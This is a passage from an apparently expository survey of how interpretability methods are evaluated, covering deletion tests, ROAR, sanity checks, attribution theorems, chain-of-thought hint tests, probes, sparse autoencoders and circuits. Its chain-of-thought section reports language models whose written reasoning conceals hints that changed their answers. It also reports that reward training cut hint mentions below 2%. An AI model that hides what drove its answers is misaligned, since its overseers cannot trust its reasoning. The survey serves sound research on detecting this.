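Deleting words lowers the score whatever the ranking, so the random orders are needed for comparison. Deleting words in explanation B's order also lowers the score, but more slowly than deleting them in random order.

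Researchers often report two summaries of such a test. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls after removing only the top-ranked parts. For the top two words in explanation A, it is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Sufficiency compares the full output with the output after keeping only those parts. With "Posting" and "Host" alone, the output is 0.70, compared with 0.90 for the full text, so these two words are enough to produce most of the full output.

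The test assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose the classifier instead adds 0.60 if the message contains "Posting" or "Host" or both. Deleting either word alone then leaves the score at 0.90, but deleting both lowers it to 0.30. Anyone who deleted one word at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. Suppose "Posting" and "Host" always occur together in the training messages because both come from the same header line. A second classifier gives "Posting" a weight of 0.10 and "Host" a weight of 0.50. Both classifiers give the same score to every training message, since the two weights add up to 0.60 in each. When a researcher deletes only "Posting", the first classifier's score falls to 0.50 and the second's to 0.80. Nothing in the training data determined which of these would happen.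 The result correctly describes how each classifier treats the altered message, but no real message would reveal the difference.

The problem is harder to avoid with images, because a researcher who removes pixels has to put something in their place. A grey square over a bird's head is itself unusual, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) warns that the output may change because the model never saw such images in training. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with several replacements, such as grey, blur and the average colour, and see whether the explanation methods keep the same ranking.

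Rahnama uses a photograph of a bird to argue that deletion tests also cannot show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. LIME gives high importance to the bird's body, but the model still labels the image as a bird when the body is blanked out. This lowers LIME's score, although the model may be at fault for making a confident prediction from an image that no longer shows the animal. The warning about unusual inputs is fair, but Rahnama also describes LIME's emphasis on the body as correct, and the only reason to think so is that a person would look there. If the model can recognise a bird from the branch and the sky, an explanation that highlights only the body is incomplete.

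### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar inputs by training new models on them. They proposed this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The researcher uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image and replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the top-ranked. She then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy on altered test images. She repeats this for larger shares, training five models for each method and share to average out random variation. Since the new models were trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the label.

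Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. Retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features had been removed and the removals reached the informative ones. But they noted that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports results for ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did badly, because the retrained models kept their original accuracy until more than 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell sooner when the pixels removed were those chosen by GradCAM, Extremal Perturbation, IBA or the paper's own method, InputIBA. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation did slightly better than the other two, and the researchers suspected this was because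 they produce smoother maps. When the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps, its results became similar to theirs.

Their suspicion is consistent with *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new model can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a solid patch. A blurry map can therefore score better even if a sharper one is closer to what the original model used.

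*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its results reveal more about which features matter in the dataset than about the particular model. Suppose a researcher deletes "Posting" from every newsgroup message and trains a new classifier, which learns to rely on "Host" and is just as accurate. ROAR would rate "Posting" as unimportant, even though the original classifier may have depended on it entirely. ROAR can therefore test whether a method finds informative features in a dataset. To test whether a heatmap shows what the original classifier used, the researcher has to keep that classifier and accept some unfamiliar inputs.

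### Randomizing the model's weights

An explanation that reflects what a model learned should change when the model loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and comparing the heatmaps before and after. In one version they randomized more and more layers until no trained weights remained, and in another they randomized one layer at a time and left the others alone.

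The simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient explanation measures how fast the output changes with each input, which here is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the explanation. A method that produces nearly the same picture for trained and random weights cannot help find faults in the trained network.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could learn no real connection between images and classes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed, and that most produced very similar maps of a handwritten zero whether the network had learned from real or shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights, and notes that they had performed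 very well on other measures.

The test can show that a heatmap does not depend on the model, but not that it describes the model correctly. A method that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass easily, because its picture would change completely when the weights were randomized.

Researchers must also decide how similar the two maps can be before the method fails the test. Adebayo and colleagues looked at the maps and also compared them using three numerical measures, including the rank correlation between pixel scores. In some cases the maps looked alike, but a measure separated the trained network from the randomized one. Researchers should judge by appearance if they claim that users can see the difference, and by the numerical measures if they feed the scores into another program.

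A more basic criticism is that the result depends on the images. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so even two very different networks may produce similar maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested this with images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the test was no longer a reason to prefer one to the other.

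This weakens the general conclusion that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. But the method is still unreliable on the images where it failed, because a user who sees the same map for a trained and a random network learns nothing about the training. Evaluators should therefore run the test on the kind of image the claim covers and report the result for that kind only.

### Planting a cue

The images with several objects also allow a stronger test, because the researcher knows which object the explanation should highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* put a digit and a shape in each image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label. A map that highlighted the digit for both networks would have been wrong for the second, even if it looked reasonable.

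This test works only if the network uses the planted cue. Suppose there are ten shapes and ten digits, paired at random, and the label is the shape. A network that looked only at the digit would be right 10% of the time, so one that is right 99% of the time must be using the shape. If each shape usually appeared with the same digit, a network could reach high accuracy using either. If its accuracy were only 60%, the researcher would not know what it did on the other 40%, and could not tell whether a poor match between the heatmap and the cue was due to the network or the explanation method.

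High accuracy also doesn't show which part of the shape the network uses. The network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a map highlighting only that corner would be faithful even though it covers little of the triangle. The test can therefore show that a map highlights the right object, but not that it is right about each pixel.

Rahnama prefers to take the right answer from a model that people can read, such as a weighted sum, and sees this as the only approach that avoids the blame problem. In the five-word classifier, "Posting" has a weight of 0.40, so an explanation that gives it 0.05 is wrong. He acknowledges that this approach has limitations. The most serious is that success on a readable model may not carry over to a neural network, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that it will.

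### A proof about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what people can infer from two popular attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Both compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average over the training data. Both are also complete, meaning that the scores φ₁, …, φₚ add up to the difference between the model's output on the input x and its average output on the baseline:

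φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average f(baseline)

They are also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

These properties tie the attributions to the baseline, which may be far from the input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant with no income a score of 0.2 and an applicant with $50,000 a score of 0.7. If the first applicant is the baseline, completeness fixes the second applicant's income attribution at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, however the model behaves at other incomes. One such model's score might keep rising with income, while another's might peak at $40,000 and be falling at $50,000. A small raise would increase the second applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but the attribution is 0.5 for both.

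Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any input and for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to tell apart. Imagine that the user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature. Her sensitivity is the share of the time she would recognise a falling model, and her specificity the share of the time she would recognise a rising one, each taken for the model on which she does worst. The theorem states that

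sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" scores 0 + 1, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. This is also true when deciding whether the output depends on the feature at all near this input.

The proof needs three conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input.
- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
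- The models under consideration are flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size are.

Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but it does not directly cover a word that is either present or absent.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on the networks people train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, measured how the output changed, and checked whether the attribution predicted the change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was close to guessing on the images,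 but predicting the effect of a single pixel is a hard test, and most people don't read a heatmap one pixel at a time.

The result leaves several things possible. If the model is a weighted sum, all of these methods describe it correctly, which is why success on such models is weak evidence about neural networks. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, the user can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can never change by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. By the formula in the paper, n random trials detect such a change with a probability of at least

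1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five trials are enough for 92%. The number of model runs needed rises steeply when features must change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to reach just over 90%.

Despite the theorem, SHAP's scores are a correct way to divide up the difference from the baseline, and claiming only that is safe. The error is to read them as predictions of what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the quantity SHAP estimates) to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. To support that claim, the study's researchers would have needed to change the rule in the model and look at the result.

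*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The argument depends on there being equally good models that work differently, like the two classifiers that divided the same weight between "Posting" and "Host".

### Hints in a model's written reasoning

Researchers test a language model's chain of thought by planting a cue in the question. They first ask the question as it stands, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the reasoning says so. The score is

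mention rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

For example, suppose a model answers B to a biology question, but answers D when the researcher adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If its reasoning for D discusses cell membranes and doesn't mention the professor, the explanation fails the test because it omits something the answer depended on.

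Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the best-known study of this kind. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. After further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

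Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint written in words changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

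Young also scored the same cases with a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent the unclear cases to three other judge models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
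| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two columns describe the same reasoning, but they differ even on which hint models conceal most. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third figure of 74.4% for keywords alone. The results differ partly because the procedures count different things. A keyword search counts any mention of a professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. Young did not check either against human labels, so we cannot say which is more accurate.

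These choices also make rates from different studies hard to compare. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the Anthropic study, but the difference is not evidence of progress. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge applied a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement.

A switch to the hinted answer can also be a coincidence, especially when there are only four options. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and hints that suggest a wrong answer. If the model then gives the suggested answer, the hint is very likely the cause.

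### What a high or low mention rate supports

A high rate shows that models acknowledge the hints in the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) examined how much acknowledgment depends on how the hint is delivered. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as political views, and measured how often the models' answers followed those preferences. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, as when an agent looks up someone's emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

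The test counted only a stated decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than counting any mention of the preference. In all 15 models, answers that followed the preference included such a statement less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also included it less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A model could therefore do well on a test that puts hints in the question and still rarely disclose its use of information from an inbox. Asking the models to attribute information to its source reduced the difference in hidden influence between the user's message and the tool for seven models but increased it for four.

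Gema and colleagues also show why the rate among influenced answers is not enough. The share of all answers that follow a cue without saying so is

hidden influence = (share that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those that say so)

Suppose one model follows 60% of cues and mentions the cue in 50% of those cases, while another follows 10% and mentions the cue in 20% of those cases. The first has the better mention rate, but 30% of its answers are influenced by a cue it doesn't mention, compared with 8% for the second. A company choosing a model for advice would probably want the second.

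Even the best hint test covers only cues that the researcher planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, answered "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasons each time. The questions contained no hint, so a hint test would not have detected the fault.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a different objection to a low rate. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that reasoning can leave out a hint and still describe much of what led to the answer. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed in every setting. They then replaced all of the failed reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers even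 though it never mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. One model, gemma-3-4b-it, mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or visual markings. They take the increase in mentions with more attempts as a sign that the models were leaving things out to be brief. But this measure has the same weakness as pass@k for agents, because a user normally reads only one answer and isn't helped by a mention of the professor in another.

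Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that hint tests may overstate the problem but consider any notable rate of omission dangerous. Much of the dispute is over the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require reasoning to mention every critical cause of the answer, so leaving out a decisive hint makes it unfaithful by definition. Zaman and Srivastava treat omission as a separate fault. Both sides can accept the same data. A low mention rate refutes the claim that a model's reasoning mentions whatever changed its answer, but the steps it wrote down may still have helped produce that answer.

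Many researchers rely on the second claim. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central part of the method or the case for safety depended on the reasoning being a true account, for instance because the researchers read it to find out where a model went wrong. Hint tests are a poor match for that use because, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes, they evaluate a whole response and not the role of each step. Barez and colleagues describe a more direct check, in which the researcher replaces one step with its negation and lets the model continue. If the model had written that a triangle's longest side is 13 cm, the researcher would change this to say that it is not 13 cm. If the model still gives the same perimeter, the answer did not depend on that sentence.

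## Testing claims about a model's internal mechanism

Researchers can also change the activations inside a network to see whether the output changes, and most claims about a model's mechanism need this kind of evidence. Researchers often instead report a score calculated without changing the activations, such as a probe's accuracy. Several of these scores can be high even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

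### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

In the earlier example, a linear probe predicted sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. The network may have computed the sentiment and stored it there. But the layer might only store which words the text contains, and the probe might have learned from its own training data that "dull" is bad and "superb" is good.

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. To check a probe for parts of speech, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "cat" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 96% on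 parts of speech and 90% on random labels, and a small one scores 94% and 65%, their selectivities are 6 and 29 points. The small probe is less accurate, but its result is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations.

A researcher can also run the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some of them seemed to respond as a result.

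In their version of the dead salmon experiment, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) correlated significantly with sentiment. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

Some of the correlations could be luck, as with the salmon. The probe's accuracy probably has a different cause. Suppose x is the list of numbers that represents a sentence at the input, and a weighted sum w·x predicts its sentiment. A random layer turns x into h = Rx, where R is a matrix of random numbers. If R is square, it almost certainly has an inverse, so

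w·x = w·(R⁻¹h)

and a probe that reads h can make exactly the same predictions. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, which may lose some of the information but rarely all of it. Nor does it matter much if the input numbers are random too, since "superb" still gets the same ones every time it appears.

A probe's accuracy on a trained network means little without its accuracy on copies of the same architecture with random weights. If chance is 50% and the probe scores 92% on the trained network and 78% on the random ones, then 28 of the 42 points above chance did not require training the network. Méloux and colleagues turned this comparison into a significance test. For probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

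They call this a very low bar, and cite a 2021 study in which probes found properties that the network did not use to reach its answers. The properties had merely carried over from its word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input.

### Removing or adding the property

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can erase it from the activations and see whether the output changes. This is the idea behind amnesic probing. In its simplest form, the researcher takes the direction v that the probe reads, scaled to length 1, and removes that part of the activations h:

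h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's reading of h′ is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The researcher then runs the rest of the network from h′.

Any damage to the activations might change the output, so the researcher should also erase random directions of the same length as v and see whether they have a smaller effect. Another useful check is to erase v and test the model on a task that doesn't depend on sentiment, such as choosing between "is" and "are". If erasing v harms performance on that task too, v carried more than sentiment.

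If the output stays the same, the network may not use sentiment, or it may have another copy of it that v doesn't capture. Training a new probe on h′ will often show which is true. Joshi and colleagues warn that a network may represent a concept in several dimensions at once, so probes trained on different datasets can each find a different part of it.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding the direction instead of removing it. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was very accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. They say that a researcher who steers a model successfully has found a control handle. A vector that makes a model more polite may also make it more formal, or push it into a state it never enters without steering. To claim that the model has an internal variable for politeness, the researcher would need to show that the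 same vector works on other kinds of text and does not change unrelated behaviour.

### How well a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations

Researchers often describe the units of a sparse autoencoder as the model's concepts. Nobody has a list of those concepts to compare the units with, so researchers use indirect measures, such as how accurately the units can reconstruct the original activations.

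The autoencoder approximates an activation x by a sum

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each dⱼ is the direction that belongs to a unit and zⱼ is how active the unit is. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard training objective, which is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, which keeps most units at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction. Researchers report reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

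Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has also learned the right units. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 units each. In the more realistic version, where some directions were active far more often than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequently active.

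TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so sparse autoencoders can succeed under good conditions. But in the realistic version, recovery rates of 7% and 43% occurred with the same explained variance, and a researcher working with a real model would see only the explained variance.

### Automated scores for units

The other common stand-in is whether a unit has a single meaning that someone can put into words. Because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of units, researchers use a language model to describe each one from texts that strongly activate it, for example as "terms related to measurements". A judge, usually another language model, then uses only that description to predict which new texts will activate the unit. The score is the share of correct predictions, and random guessing gives 0.5 if half the texts activate the unit.

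This score can distinguish between kinds of network. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied it to the neurons of a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. These neurons scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 for neurons in a model of the same width without this restriction and 0.565 for those in a smaller ordinary model.

The score depends on the choice of texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, found significantly lower scores on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included those with the strongest activity, though the units still beat the baselines. A description that fits only the passages with the strongest activity can therefore score well on a test that includes many of them.

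Even a perfect score gives little evidence of what the network does with a unit. If a unit is active only on the word "papers", the description "the word 'papers'" lets the judge answer every question correctly. Joshi and colleagues classify these scores as evidence of association, since nobody has changed the unit to see what happens.

### The same pipeline on a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. For each autoencoder, a large language model described 100 units. A judge then saw texts with some words marked and had to say whether those words were the ones that activated the unit.

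For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control on the trained model, replacing each word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word appeared. The scores then dropped to nearly chance. So the judge could not describe just any pattern, but it could describe patterns produced by a random network.

The result depends on model size. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer networks also found that the scores distinguished trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues used only one family of models and one source of descriptions, so the overlap might be smaller with others. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

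A random network can produce describable units because language already has structure. Any particular word is absent from most texts, and a random network often preserves this pattern. In the random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, one unit was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". An autoencoder that finds these units correctly describes what passes through the network, but the score doesn't show that the network learned them.

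Heap and colleagues found a measure that did show a difference. For each unit, they calculated the entropy of its activity across words,

H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w)

where p(w) is the share of the unit's activity that falls on word w. (Using base 2 gives the result in bits.) A unit that is active on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In random ones it usually stayed lower, because most units responded to one or a few words.

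High entropy isn't enough to show that a unit has learned a concept either, since the control with random embeddings had the highest entropy. The best evidence is a unit that responds to many different words and still gets a good score for its description. Heap and colleagues saw such units in the trained network, but in the random networks, descriptions usually fitted worse the more words a unit responded to. A researcher who claims to have found learned concepts could therefore report scores for only the high-entropy units, alongside those from a random network.

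### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, but randomized parts of the autoencoder and limited what it could learn. A full autoencoder learns both when each unit is active and which direction the unit adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, they fixed the directions at random values, and in another, they fixed the activity patterns. In the third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. The autoencoder had 73,728 units.

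| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To test editing, researchers changed the units active on a word such as "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan, then checked whether the model still said that people in Paris speak French.

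The table makes the baselines look more random than they were. The figures for explained variance and editing come from the baseline whose directions could move. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction r, so a unit could end up at

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions at this layer, and a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with any given concept. Training could increase that to about 0.6. With the directions completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

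The high score for descriptions has a similar limitation. The score depends on when a unit is active, which the autoencoder could still learn when only its directions were random. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the activity patterns instead, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7.

The results for single concepts are harder to dismiss. In one setting, the best unit for each concept predicted it with an average accuracy of 0.70 in both the fully trained autoencoder and the one with fixed random directions. With fixed activity patterns, the accuracy was still 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of units, some will match any given concept by chance.

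If none of the 73,728 units had any relation to sentiment, a researcher looking for the one that best separated 50 positive texts from 50 negative ones would still find about three that were right on at least 70 of the 100 texts by luck. Testing those units on new texts would show that their accuracy was luck. But a random unit that happens to point partly in the direction that separates positive texts from negative ones would stay accurate on new texts. To show that training the autoencoder mattered, a researcher would therefore have to compare its best unit with the best unit in a random autoencoder.

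### Comparisons with simpler methods

If the claim is that sparse autoencoders are useful, the natural comparison is with the simplest method that does the same job. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe several such comparisons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable units would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model.

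Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also compared methods for stopping the model from recognising that it was being tested. No method, including sparse autoencoders, worked better than a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Nanda and colleagues credit sparse autoencoders with discoveries nobody had thought to look for, such as units that distinguish people and places the model knows facts about from those it doesn't. A probe can't make such discoveries, because the researcher has to choose the property first. When researchers already know what they are looking for, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples of it instead of using an autoencoder. They have made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in their own work.

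### How ablation measures a circuit

To test whether a circuit carries out a behaviour, researchers usually keep the circuit's components and ablate all the others, which means replacing their activations with something uninformative. They then measure how much of the behaviour remains. A common formula for this faithfulness score is

F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m is a measure of the behaviour for the circuit alone, for the model with every component ablated, and for the full model. For the sentence in which Tom hands over the keys, m might be how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Tom". If the full model scores 4.0, the empty one 0 and the circuit 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 85%.

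The result depends on what replaces the missing activations. Suppose the circuit scores 3.4 when the researcher replaces each missing activation with that component's average. If she uses zeros instead, the circuit's own components may receive inputs unlike any in training, and the score might fall to 1.2, lowering the same circuit's faithfulness to 30%.

Researchers can also take the replacement activations from another prompt, as in activation patching. Sheng and Fu (2026) point out in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the choice of prompt can change which components look necessary. If the other prompt only swaps the two names, a component that tracks sentence structure has nearly the same activation in both prompts, so replacing its activation has little effect. If the other prompt has a different sentence structure, replacing that activation may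 make the model answer incorrectly.

Sheng and Fu cite 2024 experiments by Joseph Miller and colleagues and by other groups, in which choices such as the kind of ablation changed both the faithfulness scores and the claims researchers would make about circuits. Joshi and colleagues, citing Miller's work, point out that a circuit can account for a behaviour on the test prompts but be unreliable on different ones. Researchers should therefore report faithfulness for several kinds of ablation, and on prompts they did not use to find the circuit.

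### Other circuits with the same behaviour

A faithful circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the conditions of the test, but it may not be necessary, and other circuits may also be sufficient. For example, if two attention heads each write "Anna" strongly enough to decide the answer, a circuit containing only the first head would be completely faithful, and so would one containing only the second. Removing either head alone from the full model would not change the answer.

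Real models have redundant pathways. Méloux and colleagues describe the hydra effect, in which a behaviour survives the ablation of components that seemed causally important, because other pathways also produce it. An ablation that has no effect therefore does not prove that the component played no part in the original run. To find backups, a researcher can remove the whole circuit and search the rest of the model for another circuit that produces the same behaviour.

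Two researchers may agree on the components but disagree about the algorithm. A network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 could be computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same result for all four possible inputs, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining intermediate values, for instance by finding a neuron that is active when both inputs are 1.

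Méloux and colleagues report that exhaustive searches of very small networks found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. They also found that circuits are sensitive to small changes in how the researcher runs the experiment. They conclude that a circuit is an estimate and should come with a measure of uncertainty. One simple way to measure this is to repeat the search on new samples of prompts and report how often each component appears. A head that appears in 98 of 100 searches is better supported than one that appears in 40, although a single published diagram might include both.

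Sheng and Fu studied how two researchers with the same models could disagree about whether the models share a circuit. They trained models to predict the next command in short logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, such as combining p and q into "p and q", and others needed several. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which steps each one required. They then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

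The two models' circuits shared few connections between components, and in some cases the overlap was close to chance. The overlap between their ten highest-scoring attention heads was high, but many heads had equal scores, and the result depended on breaking those ties with a fixed rule. Breaking them at random reduced the overlap sharply.

For example, suppose the same 40 heads tie for first place in both models. If the program takes the first ten in the list, the two circuits will match perfectly. If it picks ten at random for each model, the circuits will share 2.5 heads on average, so the perfect match comes mostly from the order of the list.

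Other comparisons were more stable. Sheng and Fu looked at components that appeared in the circuit for proofs with several rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. Removing these components from a model with many zero weights lowered its accuracy on proofs with several rules but largely preserved it on the matching single-rule tasks. The single-rule tasks serve as a control, so the result supports the claim that the model needs these components to combine rules. It doesn't establish that every model trained on these proofs would use the same components.

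Claims about the kind of algorithm a model uses may also be more robust than claims about particular attention heads. Sheng and Fu cite a 2024 study in which algorithms and types of component persisted through training and across model sizes, even when individual heads changed. A researcher who finds this pattern could claim that models of this kind solve the task in a similar way, but not that a certain head in layer 9 is always responsible.

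### Practical success or ruling out rivals

Researchers disagree about whether they should try to establish such claims at all. Nanda and colleagues propose judging work on a model's internals by whether it succeeds at practical tasks. They call these proxy tasks because the real goal usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet. A proxy task is good if success at it would make a researcher believe she had made progress towards that goal.

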